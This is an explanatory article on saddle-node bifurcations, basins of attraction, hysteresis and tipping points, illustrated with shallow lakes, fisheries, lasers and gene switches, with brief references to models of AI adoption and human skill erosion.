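# Saddle-node bifurcations, hysteresis and tipping points, and whether AI dynamics have them

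## Equilibria, feedback and basins of attraction

A saddle-node bifurcation, or fold, occurs when a slowly changing condition makes a stable state of a system meet an unstable one. Both states disappear, and the system moves to another state, often a distant one. The word "bifurcation" goes back to Henri Poincaré's 1885 paper on the equilibrium of rotating fluid masses. Ecologists and climate scientists later used the mathematics to explain abrupt changes in lakes and ice sheets. Researchers now ask whether AI dynamics have such bifurcations because, as *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) argues, people who rely on AI may lose the skill to work without it, which would make AI even more attractive.

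The usual example is a shallow lake. Lake Veluwe, in the central Netherlands, was formed by land reclamation in 1957. It covers about 3,000 hectares and has a mean depth of 1.5 metres. In its first years the water was clear to the bottom, even in summer, and stoneworts (large algae that grow like rooted plants) grew in meadows on the lake bed. Waste-water plants and streams from farmland carried more and more phosphorus into the lake. *Resilience of Alternative Stable States during the Recovery of Shallow Lakes* (Ibelings, Portielje and colleagues, 2007) estimates from old counts of plant-eating birds that stoneworts covered about 60% of the lake in the early 1960s and about 10% in 1967 and 1968. By the early 1970s the stoneworts had gone, cyanobacteria bloomed all year round, and visibility in the water was less than 20 centimetres.

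Phosphorus rose gradually, but the lake changed into a different kind of lake within about a decade. The phosphorus level alone does not determine which state the lake is in. The stoneworts disappeared at concentrations above 0.20 milligrams per litre and came back, around 1990, only below 0.10. At levels in between, the lake had plants in the 1960s and none in the early 1980s.

Scheffer, Hosper and colleagues (1993), in *Alternative Equilibria in Shallow Lakes*, traced this behaviour to a feedback loop between plants and murky water. Murky water shades the lake bottom and kills the plants there. Living plants keep the water clear in several ways: they hold down the sediment, take up nutrients that algae would otherwise use, release substances toxic to algae, and shelter tiny algae-eating animals from fish. Because plants and murkiness each reduce the other, the feedback is positive, so a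 small increase in murkiness kills some plants and the water then becomes murkier still.

Such a loop is a reinforcing feedback, in which a change in the state causes further change in the same direction. It can amplify change in either direction, so the same loop can keep a clear lake clear and a turbid lake turbid. A stabilising feedback opposes the change that set it off. For instance, as algae multiply, they use up the available phosphorus, which slows their growth.

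Researchers dispute how many real lakes fit this account. Ibelings and colleagues concede that field data alone cannot prove that alternative stable states exist. In *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023) simulated lake records with and without two equilibria and compared them with data from 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. Averaging the lake data over more years made them fit a single line better, whereas two alternative states should have separated them into two clusters. With five-year means, phosphorus and nitrogen together explained about 84% of the variation in chlorophyll, a pigment used to measure algae.

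That is a serious challenge, but only 99 of the lakes had five years of data, and the test covered only chlorophyll. In Lake Veluwe, chlorophyll fell promptly with phosphorus, while stirred-up sediment kept the water murky for years. A separate analysis of nine long lake records, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, also concluded that many accepted regime shifts are not critical transitions, ecologists' term for shifts between alternative stable states. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* still treats shallow lakes as the standard example. They remain the easiest place to see the mechanism, even if it turns out to operate in fewer of them than ecologists once thought.

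### Reading equilibria from a graph

The mathematics starts from one equation:

dx/dt = f(x, r)

Here x is the state variable, the quantity being modelled, such as the turbidity of the water. The left-hand side is the rate at which x changes. The control parameter r is a condition, such as the nutrient supply, that changes slowly compared with x and that the modeller treats as set from outside. The function f gives the rate of change for each combination of x and r.

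The modeller chooses which quantity to treat as a parameter, and can choose poorly. The concentration of dissolved phosphorus in a lake depends partly on the plants that absorb it and the sediment that releases it, so the amount of phosphorus flowing in from outside is a better control parameter.

A definite f makes the rest concrete. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, use this one as a test case:

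f(x, r) = 3x − x³ + r

Let x be turbidity measured from a midpoint, negative for clear water and positive for turbid water, and let r be the nutrient level on an arbitrary scale. The formula does not describe an actual lake, but it has the right general shape. The term 3x is a reinforcing feedback because it pushes x further from the midpoint, whichever side x is on. The term −x³ is a stabilising feedback, weak near the midpoint and strong far from it.

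With r fixed at 1, the graph of f against x shows how the state changes. Where the curve is above the horizontal axis, x increases, and where it is below, x decreases. The value of f is 3 at x = −2, −1 at x = −1, 1 at x = 0 and −1 at x = 2, so the curve crosses the axis three times, at about −1.53, −0.35 and 1.88. These crossings are the equilibria, the values of x at which the state stops changing.

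The stability of an equilibrium depends on the direction in which the curve crosses the axis. At −1.53 the curve crosses downwards, so a lake that is slightly clearer or more turbid than this returns to −1.53, and the equilibrium is stable. The equilibrium at 1.88 is stable for the same reason. At −0.35 the curve crosses upwards, so even the smallest displacement grows, and the equilibrium is unstable. A lake could in principle sit exactly at −0.35, but no real lake would stay there.

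The steepness of the crossing also determines how fast a small disturbance grows or shrinks. Close to an equilibrium x*, the curve is approximately a straight line with slope f′(x*), so a small displacement u approximately follows du/dt = f′(x*)·u. It grows exponentially if the slope is positive and shrinks exponentially if the slope is negative. At a stable equilibrium, the size of the slope, k = |f′(x*)|, is the recovery rate, the rate at which a small disturbance dies out. For the clear state at r = 1, the slope is 3 − 3 × 1.53², or about −4.0. A disturbance there shrinks to 37% of its initial size in 1/k, or about a quarter of a time unit.

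A system with a reinforcing feedback does not necessarily have two stable states. A second stable equilibrium can exist only if reinforcement outweighs the opposing effects over some range of states. For example, if we add another stabilising term, −4x, to the formula above, the reinforcing term 3x is still present, but the sum becomes −x − x³ + r. This slopes downwards everywhere and crosses the axis exactly once for any value of r, so the system has only one equilibrium.

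Scheffer and colleagues therefore expected two states only in shallow lakes of fairly even depth, where plants can occupy most of the lake and a small change in turbidity affects a large share of them at once. Frigerio and colleagues find a similar condition in their model of AI use. As people lose skill, they turn more to AI, but AI-assisted work loses value as it becomes more alike. With the simplest form of penalty for this sameness, the model has two stable states only if the first effect exceeds the second by a sufficient margin.

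### Basins and the ball in a landscape

A system is bistable when it has two stable equilibria at the same parameter value. Its starting state then determines which one it reaches. The basin of attraction of a stable equilibrium is the set of starting states from which the system settles there. The name comes from geography, where rain that falls anywhere in a river's drainage basin ends up in the same river. In the illustration at r = 1, every lake that starts below −0.35 becomes clear, and every lake that starts above it becomes turbid. The unstable equilibrium matters in practice mainly because it is the boundary between the basins.

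Flooded gravel pits at Great Linford in England come close to a natural experiment on how a lake's starting condition affects its later state. Scheffer and colleagues report that workers dug some of the 14 lakes dry and others wet, and that wet digging left the water full of fine silt. Decades later, the wet-dug lakes were still turbid and bare, while the dry-dug ones were still clear and full of plants. In 1987 managers removed part of the fish stock from one of the turbid lakes. The water cleared, and large weed beds grew for the first time in the lake's 25 years. The lake was still in that state when Scheffer and colleagues wrote. This is consistent with the fish removal pushing the lake across a basin boundary, although they warn that any single case may have other explanations.

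For any equation with one state variable, one can define a height V(x) = −∫f dx, so that the state always moves downhill at a speed equal to the slope. Stable equilibria are then valley floors and unstable ones are hilltops. In the illustration, V = −(3/2)x² + x⁴/4 − rx. At r = 0, the hilltop is 2.25 units above each of two equally deep valleys. At r = 1, it is only 0.78 above the clear valley and 4.23 above the turbid one. The clear equilibrium has moved only from −1.73 to −1.53, but a much smaller push would now send the system over the hilltop. The state of a system can therefore be a poor guide to how large a disturbance it can withstand.

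The picture of a ball rolling on a landscape has limits. A real ball gathers speed, overshoots the valley floor and rolls back, but the state in this equation has no momentum, so it moves like a ball in thick syrup. The height is the function whose slope gives the speed, not a physical energy. With two or more state variables, such a landscape usually does not exist, because the state can move in cycles, and something that only rolls downhill cannot return to where it started. Basins still exist with more variables, but their boundary becomes a curve or a surface. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, which tracks both AI use and average skill, two populations with the same level of AI use can end up in different long-run states because their average skill differed at the start.

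### What changes when the parameter changes

Everything so far held r fixed. Repeating the exercise for many values of r, and plotting the equilibria against r, gives a bifurcation diagram. By convention solid lines mark stable equilibria and dashed lines unstable ones. A few values from the illustration show what such a diagram contains:

| Parameter r | Stable, clear | Unstable | Stable, turbid | Recovery rate of the clear state |
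|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −2.10 | none | none | 10.3 |
| 0 | −1.73 | 0 | 1.73 | 6.0 |
| 1 | −1.53 | −0.35 | 1.88 | 4.0 |
| 1.9 | −1.18 | −0.81 | 1.99 | 1.2 |
| 3 | none | none | 2.10 | none |

A bifurcation is a change in the number or stability of the equilibria as the parameter varies, and the table contains two of them, at r = −2 and r = 2. Solving a cubic equation for x is awkward, so Barfuss (2025), in the teaching notes *Tipping elements*, solves for the parameter instead, which here gives r = x³ − 3x, then computes r for each x and swaps the axes. Barfuss also builds the diagram by running simulations from several starting states at each parameter value and recording where they settle. Simulating this way reveals only the stable branches, as does passively observing a real system. Observers don't see a lake resting at its unstable equilibrium, so they have to infer the basin boundary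 from disturbances that did or did not push the lake across it.

A bifurcation diagram describes a series of separate systems, each with its own constant r, which Ashwin and colleagues call "frozen" systems. In a real lake, the nutrients keep rising while the water responds, so the diagram applies only if the state can keep up with the moving equilibrium. If r rises at a steady speed v, the clear equilibrium in the illustration moves at speed v/k, where k is again the recovery rate. The state falls behind until its recovery speed, k times the gap, equals v/k, so the gap settles at about v/k².

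With v = 0.1, the gap is about 0.006 at r = 1, too small to matter. At r = 1.9 the same formula gives 0.07, a fifth of the distance to the basin boundary, and the formula is becoming unreliable because k is falling quickly. Whether a change is slow depends on the recovery rate, so a rise in nutrients that was slow enough at first can become too fast later. Ashwin and colleagues show that for slow enough forcing, the state tracks a branch of stable equilibria as long as the branch continues. If the parameter moves too fast, the system can leave the branch even though the branch never ends. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) demonstrates this with a simple model of the climate's energy balance.

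This separation of timescales is an assumption that needs checking in every application. It holds only partly in Lake Veluwe. Algae responded promptly when phosphorus inputs fell in 1979, but loose sediment that had built up over the preceding years kept the water murky, so at least one component of the state changed about as slowly as the nutrients did.

Models of AI use also depend on assumptions about which processes are faster, and these assumptions differ. In one stability argument, *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) assumes that skills adjust faster than adoption changes. Frigerio and colleagues assume the reverse in the simplest version of their model, where people switch between working with and without AI much faster than their skills change. They then trace their bifurcation diagram by varying the benefit of AI slowly. They cite studies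 that put the half-life of unpractised cognitive skills at weeks to months. Actual users would therefore follow the diagram's branches only if the benefit changed little over several half-lives, but the same paper describes AI capabilities as evolving rapidly.

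## The saddle-node bifurcation

In the illustration dx/dt = 3x − x³ + r, the clear state and the basin boundary approach each other as r rises, and above r = 2 both are gone. The cubic makes it hard to see why, so mathematicians study the event in the simplest equation that has it:

dx/dt = r + x²

The graph of the right-hand side against x is a parabola whose lowest point, at x = 0, has height r. When r is negative, the parabola crosses the horizontal axis at two equilibria, x = −√(−r) and x = +√(−r). The first is stable because the curve crosses downwards there, and the second is unstable because the curve crosses upwards. As r rises, the equilibria move toward each other, and at r = 0 they meet where the parabola touches the axis. When r is positive, the parabola lies entirely above the axis and there are no equilibria.

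| Parameter r | Stable equilibrium | Unstable equilibrium | Recovery rate | Time for a disturbance to shrink to 37% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| −0.25 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| −0.01 | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 5 |
| +0.01 | none | none | none | none |

The recovery rate comes from the slope of the parabola, which is 2x. At the stable equilibrium the slope is −2√(−r), so the recovery rate is k = 2√(−r). The gap between the two equilibria is also 2√(−r). Both shrink in proportion to the square root of the distance to the fold, so most of the decline comes late. When r has covered 99% of the way from −1 to 0, k is still a tenth of its original value, and it falls to zero over the last 1%.

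The stable equilibrium also moves faster and faster as r rises. Raising r from −1 to −0.99 moves it by 0.005, while raising r from −0.01 to 0 moves it by 0.1, twenty times as far. Both changes raise f by 0.01 at every x, but in the second case the curve is much flatter where it crosses the axis, so the same lift shifts the crossing point farther. The shift per unit of r is 1/k, or 1/(2√(−r)), which grows without limit as r approaches 0.

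At r = 0, dx/dt = x² is positive on both sides of the equilibrium, so states to the left approach it and states to the right move away. UC San Diego's *Bifurcations*, a chapter of physics lecture notes, calls such an equilibrium half-stable. The approach from the left is slow. A state that starts at −1 follows x = −1/(1 + t), so it is still at −0.1 after 9 time units, whereas exponential recovery at a rate of 1 would have brought it to about −0.0001. Just above the fold, at r = 0.01, the state passes x = 0 at a speed of only 0.01, so it spends a long time near where the equilibrium used to be.

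The same lecture notes contain an example in which these formulas hold exactly. A population, say of fish, grows logistically while people remove a constant catch h:

dn/dt = n(1 − n) − h

Here n is the stock as a fraction of its unfished level, and time and catch are scaled to remove the other constants. Substituting x = ½ − n gives dx/dt = (h − ¼) + x², so r = h − ¼. A catch of 0.16 leaves a stable stock of 0.8, and a catch of 0.24 leaves 0.6. At 0.25 the catch equals the stock's maximum growth rate, and the stable and unstable equilibria meet at 0.5. Raising the catch by about 4% from 0.24, which looks sustainable, therefore removes the stable equilibrium.

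### Why other systems look like this one near a fold

Most equations don't reduce exactly to r + x², but they do approximately near any point that meets four conditions. In these conditions, f_x is the slope of f in x when r is held fixed, f_r is the change in f per unit of r when x is held fixed, and f_xx is the rate at which f_x changes with x.

- f = 0, so the point is an equilibrium.
- f_x = 0, so its recovery rate is zero.
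- f_r ≠ 0, so changing the parameter lifts or lowers the curve at that point.
- f_xx ≠ 0, so the curve bends there, touching the axis and turning back instead of crossing it.

Rosales (2004) points out in *Bifurcations* that any bifurcation of an equilibrium in one variable requires f_x = 0. If the slope is not zero, raising the graph of f slightly moves the crossing but cannot remove it or change its stability. A zero slope is not sufficient for a bifurcation. The equation dx/dt = r − x³ has zero slope at x = 0 when r = 0, but it has exactly one equilibrium for every r, and that equilibrium is always stable. It violates the condition that f_xx be nonzero. A recovery rate that falls to zero therefore does not by itself prove that a state is about to disappear.

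The derivation uses a Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function near a point by its derivatives there. Let y = x − x_c and s = r − r_c be the distances from the fold. Then

f ≈ f(x_c, r_c) + f_x·y + f_r·s + ½f_xx·y² + f_xr·y·s + ½f_rr·s² + …

The first two terms are zero by assumption. Writing A for f_r and B for ½f_xx, and dropping everything after the y² term, leaves

dy/dt ≈ A·s + B·y²

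We keep y² and drop y·s, although both are products of two small numbers, because equilibria near a fold are at a distance of about √|s| from it. If s is 0.0001, then y is about 0.01, so y² is about as large as s, while y·s and y³ are a hundred times smaller and s² is smaller still. Rosales admits that this choice of scales can only be justified afterwards, "because it works".

Rescaling the state and time then removes the constants A and B. If either is negative, reversing the direction of x or r (or both) makes them positive. With both positive, setting u = √(B/A)·y and τ = √(AB)·t gives du/dτ = s + u², which mathematicians call the normal form of the bifurcation.

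Undoing the change of units gives square-root laws for any fold. The two equilibria are at x_c ± √(−A·s/B), and the recovery rate of the stable one is 2√(−A·B·s). For the lake illustration, whose clear state disappears at x = −1 and r = 2, A is 1 and B is 3. The laws are accurate close to the fold and get worse further away:

| Parameter r | Clear state, exact | Clear state, square-root law | Recovery rate, exact | Recovery rate, square-root law |
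|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.99 | −1.057 | −1.058 | 0.353 | 0.346 |
| 1.9 | −1.177 | −1.183 | 1.16 | 1.10 |
| 1 | −1.532 | −1.577 | 4.04 | 3.46 |
| 0 | −1.732 | −1.816 | 6.00 | 4.90 |

The error in the recovery rate grows from 2% at r = 1.99 to 18% at r = 0. How close r must be to the bifurcation for acceptable accuracy depends on the neglected terms, which differ from system to system.

Rosales also proves an exact version. Near the fold, the equilibria form a parabola-shaped curve r = R(x), so we can relabel the state as X to make R exactly X². Then f is r − X² multiplied by a factor that is never zero nearby. This factor changes how fast the state moves but not its direction, so we can absorb it into a new time variable T that runs at a variable rate. This gives dX/dT = r − X², which is the normal form with its signs reversed. *Saddle-node bifurcation* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes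 the two systems as "locally topologically equivalent". Near the fold, they have the same number of equilibria, with the same stability, and the state moves between them in the same directions.

### The saddle and the node

With one variable there is no saddle to be seen, only one point that attracts and another that repels. The name makes sense with a second variable. McGehee (2023), in *Introduction to the Mathematics of Climate*, uses a pair of equations in which y simply decays:

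dx/dt = r + x²

dy/dt = −y

At r = −1 the equilibria are (−1, 0) and (1, 0). Disturbances around (−1, 0) shrink in every direction, at a rate of 2 along x and 1 along y, so this point is called a node. Disturbances around (1, 0) shrink along y but grow along x, so this point is called a saddle. The name comes from a horse's saddle, where a ball rolls back to the middle if pushed towards the horse's head but falls off if pushed sideways.

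The saddle lies on the boundary of the node's basin of attraction, the line x = 1. A system that starts on this line moves along it to the saddle. A system that starts to the left ends at the node, and for one that starts to the right, x increases without limit. When r reaches 0, the node and the saddle merge, and the basin boundary disappears with them. The y direction plays no part in this, since disturbances along y die out at a rate of 1 before, during and after the bifurcation.

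Realistic models have more variables, but a fold still involves only one direction. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics article uses the centre manifold theorem, which guarantees a curve through the fold point along which the system follows a one-variable equation like those above. In the other directions, disturbances die out or grow at rates that stay away from zero. This is why a one-variable equation can describe the collapse of a lake with many interacting species. But the critical direction is usually a mixture of variables and may not match anything researchers measure. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, for example, it would generally combine AI use and average skill.

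### Transcritical and pitchfork bifurcations

*Black hole evolutions* (2026) lists two other standard ways in which equilibria of a one-variable system change as a single parameter varies. In a transcritical bifurcation, two equilibria meet and exchange stability, and neither disappears. Its normal form is

du/dt = ru − u²

with equilibria at u = 0 and u = r. When r is negative, 0 is stable and r is unstable. When r is positive, it is the other way round. The recovery rate of the stable equilibrium is |r|, so it falls in a straight line to zero and rises again on the other side.

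A laser is the standard example. In the simple model in UC San Diego's notes, excited atoms emit photons at a rate proportional to the number of photons already in the cavity, and photons leak out at a constant rate per photon. Zero photons is therefore an equilibrium at any pumping power. Below a threshold power, photons leak out faster than they are emitted, and this equilibrium is stable. Above the threshold, it is unstable, and the number of photons settles at a positive level. That level grows from zero in proportion to the power above the threshold, so the light turns on at the threshold without a jump in intensity.

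A pitchfork bifurcation occurs in systems with a mirror symmetry, where u and −u behave identically. Its normal form is

du/dt = ru − u³

When r is negative, the only equilibrium is 0, and it is stable. When r is positive, 0 is unstable, with a stable equilibrium on each side at ±√r. For example, a straight rod pressed at both ends stays straight up to a critical load and then buckles left or right. This version is the supercritical pitchfork. In the subcritical version, du/dt = ru + u³, the outer equilibria are unstable and exist only when r is negative. They approach 0 as r rises, and when 0 loses its stability there is no stable state nearby, so the system can jump, as it can at a fold.

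### Why one expects a fold

A system with one changing parameter can run into a fold without any special arrangement, because a fold only has to satisfy two equations, f = 0 and f_x = 0. With r fixed, x is the only unknown, and in general the equations have no solution. If r can vary, there are two unknowns, and solutions typically exist at isolated points. *RG Flows and Bifurcations* (2016), a physics paper that applies bifurcation theory to quantum field theories, extends this count to other bifurcations. A transcritical bifurcation also requires f_r = 0, which makes three equations for two unknowns, and a pitchfork requires f_xx = 0 as well, which makes four. These extra conditions are met reliably only when something in the system enforces them, such as a rule that photons are produced only when some are already present, or a symmetry between left and right.

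Adding a small constant δ to r + x² only moves the fold from r = 0 to r = −δ, and adding a small term δx moves it to r = δ²/4. Rosales proves that any small smooth change has this kind of effect. The merged equilibrium at exactly r = 0 is fragile, because the slightest change splits it in two or removes it, but the Encyclopedia of Mathematics article *Saddle node* notes that the bifurcation "is robust and cannot be perturbed away". A parameter that passes through the critical region still crosses a fold, slightly earlier or later.

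The transcritical bifurcation does not survive the same treatment. With a small constant added, the equation becomes

du/dt = δ + ru − u²

and its equilibria are at (r ± √(r² + 4δ))/2. If δ is positive, there are two of them for every r and they never meet, so the bifurcation has gone and the stable state changes smoothly. Real lasers are like this, because atoms also emit some photons spontaneously and the threshold is slightly rounded. If δ is negative, the equilibria disappear whenever |r| is less than 2√(−δ). A perturbation of −0.01 therefore replaces one transcritical bifurcation with two folds, at r = −0.2 and r = 0.2, and leaves no equilibrium between them. *Dispersive Friedmann universes and synchronization* (2022) describes the same two outcomes, and *Advanced Differential Equations* (2020) notes that any non-zero δ, however small, destroys the original structure.

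Adding a constant h changes a pitchfork differently, giving du/dt = h + ru − u³. A positive h favours positive u, as when a rod is slightly bent to begin with. The single stable state then moves smoothly to the positive side as r rises and never bifurcates. A stable state on the negative side still exists for large enough r, but it now appears together with an unstable state in a separate fold. According to the formula in UC San Diego's notes, this fold is at r = 1.89·|h|^(2/3), or about 0.09 for h = 0.01. The lake illustration uses this equation with r fixed at 3 and h varying to represent the nutrient level.

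Authors disagree about the codimension of a transcritical bifurcation, which is the number of parameters that must be adjusted to bring it about. *RG Flows and Dynamical Systems* (2021) gives the fold a codimension of one and the transcritical bifurcation two, while *Dispersive Friedmann universes and synchronization* gives both a codimension of one. The lecture notes *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* suggest how to reconcile the figures. At the critical parameter value, both bifurcations have the same equation, du/dt = −u². This system lies on the boundary between systems that have two equilibria near this point and systems that have none. In a fold, changing the parameter carries the system across the boundary, whereas in a transcritical bifurcation the system touches the boundary and returns to the side it came from. The system at the critical value is equally common in both cases,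 which would give both a codimension of one, but touching the boundary without crossing it takes a coincidence, which would explain the figure of two.

The argument for folds depends on which perturbations are possible because, as Rosales stresses, a system is robust only relative to some class of changes. If nothing can bring an extinct species back, every realistic change to a population model leaves zero as an equilibrium, and a transcritical bifurcation at zero is as robust as a fold. The same would hold for a technology that people adopt only after seeing someone else use it. But if even a few people try it unprompted, δ is positive and the threshold becomes a smooth rise in adoption. To apply the argument to a real system, one has to know whether the system's special structure is exact.

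The count also doesn't imply that every system with a changing parameter has a fold. The lake example has none once the stabilising term −4x is added. In systems with two or more variables, a stable equilibrium can also give way to a regular oscillation, which is called a Hopf bifurcation. The equilibrium still exists but becomes unstable. *RG Flows and Bifurcations* lists this as the only change to an equilibrium, besides the fold, that needs just one adjustable parameter.

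### What the normal form leaves out

The reduction to r + x² is valid only near the fold. It shows that a stable state disappears, but not where the system goes afterwards. In the normal form, x grows without limit once r is positive. The turbidity of a real lake is bounded, so terms that were negligible at the fold must become significant further away.

The lake illustration shows how. Measured from the fold, with y = x + 1, its equation is exactly

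dy/dt = (r − 2) + 3y² − y³

The expansion keeps 3y² and drops y³, but the dropped term determines the size of the jump. At r = 2, the only other equilibrium is at y = 3, where y³ equals 3y², and the lake moves there when the clear state disappears. If the coefficient of y³ were 100 instead of 1, the normal form at the fold would be identical, but the new state would be only 0.03 away and the change might pass unnoticed.

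Models that are indistinguishable close to the fold can also end up in different kinds of states. In the fishery model with a constant catch, the stock falls through zero and becomes negative, which is meaningless and happens because the catch continues when no fish are left. UC San Diego's notes replace the constant catch with a harvest that shrinks when the population is small, a form taken from a model of budworm moths in spruce forests. With one choice of constants (a carrying capacity of 9 in the model's units), the high equilibrium disappears in a fold at a population of about 4.25, and the population then settles at about 0.50. Another model in the notes describes an imaginary animal that reproduces only in company, and its population falls to zero.

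Some systems never settle after the equilibria disappear. *Perturbation theory of dynamical systems* treats the case where the path leading away from the fold point loops round and returns to it from the other side, so the system then goes round the loop for ever. A simple equation with this behaviour is dθ/dt = r + 1 − cos θ, where θ is an angle. Near θ = 0 the right-hand side is approximately r + θ²/2, an ordinary fold. Once r is positive, the angle keeps turning and slows down each time it passes θ = 0, where the equilibria merged.

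## Hysteresis and irreversibility

To find out where a system goes after a fold, and whether it can come back, we need an equation with a second stable state. A simple one is

dx/dt = r + x − x³

This is the lake illustration with the reinforcing term 3x reduced to x. Its equilibria satisfy r = x³ − x. The folds occur where the slope of r + x − x³ with respect to x, which is 1 − 3x², equals zero. This happens at x = −0.577, where r = +0.385, and at x = +0.577, where r = −0.385. The lower stable state exists only when r is below +0.385 and the upper one only when r is above −0.385, so the system is bistable between the folds.

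Suppose r starts at −0.6 and rises so slowly that the state always has time to settle. At first the only equilibrium is −1.22. When r passes −0.385, an upper stable state appears at +0.577, but the system remains in the basin of the lower one. The state rises to −1 at r = 0 and −0.79 at r = 0.3. At r = +0.385 it reaches −0.577, where it meets the unstable equilibrium and both disappear. The only equilibrium left is +1.155, so the state moves there.

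When r falls again, the lower stable state reappears as soon as r drops below +0.385, but the system stays in the upper basin. At r = 0 the system is at +1, although it was at −1 for the same r on the way up. It stays in the upper state until r = −0.385, where that state has fallen to +0.577 and disappears in the second fold. The system then drops to the lower state at −1.155, which completes the hysteresis loop.

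| Parameter r | State while r rises | State while r falls |
|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −1.22 | −1.22 |
| −0.3 | −1.13 | 0.79 |
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 1.13 |
| 0.6 | 1.22 | 1.22 |

This dependence on whether r is rising or falling is hysteresis. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) defines it as the asymmetry between the thresholds for the forward and backward transitions, which here are 0.77 apart. Lowering r slightly just after the jump does not reverse it. At r = 0.37 the state was −0.67 on the way up, but it is 1.15 when r returns to that value.

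In the landscape picture, the upper valley is deeper than the lower one once r is positive. At r = 0.3 it is 0.59 units deeper, and the hill that keeps the state in the lower valley is only 0.025 high. Galileo Unbound's *Biased Double-well Potential*, a physics blog post, calls a state held in the shallower valley metastable and attributes hysteresis to it. The state's motion depends only on the local slope, so the deeper valley has no effect until the hill disappears.

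### Hysteresis and lag

A loop on a graph of a system's state against a parameter does not prove that the system is bistable. The equation dx/dt = r − x has only one equilibrium, x = r. If r rises at a steady speed v, x trails behind at r − v, and if r falls at the same speed, x trails at r + v. This lag leaves the two paths 2v apart. The gap shrinks as r changes more slowly, from 0.2 at v = 0.1 to 0.02 at v = 0.01. In the bistable cubic equation, the two paths at r = 0 remain about 2 apart however slowly r changes.

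Rabbah and Chow (2020), in *The Impact of Multistability on Hysteresis Arising in Linear and Nonlinear Systems*, use this difference as a test. They feed an equation an input that rises and falls periodically, lower the frequency towards zero, and check whether a closed loop of finite size remains. For the cubic equation, the loop remains and the jumps approach r = ±0.385. The test also excludes quantities that only add up their input, such as dx/dt = r, because their loops grow without limit as the sweep slows and the input has longer to accumulate.

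A system can pass the test without having a fold. In the Duhem model, which physicists use to describe magnets, the state changes only while the input is changing, so the model has a continuous range of equilibria instead of two separate ones. Rabbah and Chow show that its loops persist however fast or slowly the input changes, but without jumps.

Lag is easy to remove in a simulation. Barfuss, for example, holds the parameter fixed at each of 101 values and lets the state settle before moving to the next. People who study real lakes can't do this. Lake Veluwe lost its stoneworts at one phosphorus level and regained them at another, and part of that gap may be lag, because the returning plants needed years to build up a store of spores and other propagules in the sediment.

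Ibelings and colleagues have other evidence that the lake was bistable. For several years, the water was clear above the returning plants and turbid in the rest of the lake, with sharp boundaries between the two. The clear patches also recovered quickly after a storm. But the plants had come back in the shallowest places, so the clear and turbid areas also differed in depth.

### When a jump becomes a smooth change

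The size of the loop depends on the strength of the reinforcing feedback. To vary it, we can give that term its own parameter, a:

dx/dt = r + ax − x³

The slope is now a − 3x², which is zero at x = ±√(a/3). Putting this into r = x³ − ax gives folds at

r = ±2(a/3)^(3/2)

| Feedback a | Folds at r = | Distance between folds | Size of the jump in x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | ±2 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | ±0.385 | 0.77 | 1.73 |
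| 0.5 | ±0.136 | 0.27 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | ±0.012 | 0.024 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 0 (merged) | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | none | none | none |

As a falls, the folds move closer together, and at a = 0 they merge. Mathematicians call this point a cusp because the two lines of folds meet in a sharp tip on a plot of a against r. When a is negative, there is exactly one equilibrium for every r, so the state rises smoothly as r increases and returns along the same path as r decreases. Weakening the reinforcing feedback enough therefore turns an abrupt change with hysteresis into a gradual, reversible one.

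As a falls toward 0, the distance between the folds shrinks faster than the jump. At a = 0.1 the state still jumps by 0.55, but lowering r by 0.024 is enough to reverse it. Just beyond the cusp, at a = −0.1, there are no folds, but the state still rises from −0.28 to +0.28 as r goes from −0.05 to +0.05. With a little noise in the data, these two cases would be hard to tell apart, so the steepness of a change is weak evidence about whether it is reversible.

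Someone who controls both parameters can also avoid the jump by going around the cusp. Starting at r = −0.6 and a = 1, they could lower a to −1, raise r to 0.6 and then return a to 1. The state would move gradually from −1.22 to +1.22 without passing through a fold, and reversing the steps would bring it back just as gradually.

The bacterium *E. coli* shows both effects in the laboratory. One of its genes for using lactose makes permease, a protein that carries lactose-like molecules into the cell. Inside, these molecules switch on the permease gene, so the cell takes in more of them. Researchers set the control parameter, which is the concentration outside the cell of TMG, a lactose substitute that the cells cannot digest. According to *The Transcriptional Heat Shock Response of Salmonella Typhimurium Shows Hysteresis*, which summarises earlier measurements, the concentration needed to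 switch cells on is ten times the one below which they switch off.

Mutants that cannot transport TMG into the cell lack this feedback, and *Relatively slow stochastic gene-state switching in the presence of positive feedback* reports that they have only one steady state. Experiments also find no bistability when the DNA cannot bend into a loop at the place where a repressor protein binds. The paper's model still has two stable states in that case, but over a much narrower range of concentrations, so an experiment could easily miss them.

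The evidence for whole ecosystems is similar but weaker. *Manipulating the strength of organism–environment feedback increases nonlinearity and apparent hysteresis* describes an experiment that measured hysteresis as the average difference between the ecosystem's state while the environmental driver was rising and its state while the driver was falling. Lag would also produce such a difference, so the hysteresis can only be called apparent.

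### Tipping points and critical masses

People use "threshold" to mean either a tipping point, which is the parameter value at which a stable state disappears, or a critical mass, which is the value of the state at the unstable equilibrium that separates the two basins. In the cubic equation, the tipping points are at r = ±0.385, but the critical mass depends on r. It is +0.34 at r = −0.3, zero at r = 0 and −0.34 at r = 0.3.

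*Critical transitions in rainfall manipulation experiments on grasslands* defines one set of thresholds for annual rainfall, the parameter, and another for plant productivity, the state. A collapse threshold is of little use unless the reader knows which of these it refers to. The grassland will degrade if the climate stays drier than the rainfall threshold, but a single event that destroys enough grass to push productivity below its own threshold can have the same effect in an unchanged climate.

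A temporary push can therefore move a bistable system permanently without crossing any fold. When r = 0 and the state starts at −1, a disturbance that raises it to −0.1 has no lasting effect, and the state returns to −1. If the disturbance raises it to +0.1, the state reaches 0.9 in about three time units and settles at 1. Since r stays at zero throughout, there is no change in r to reverse. Returning the system to −1 at r = 0 requires pushing the state back below zero.

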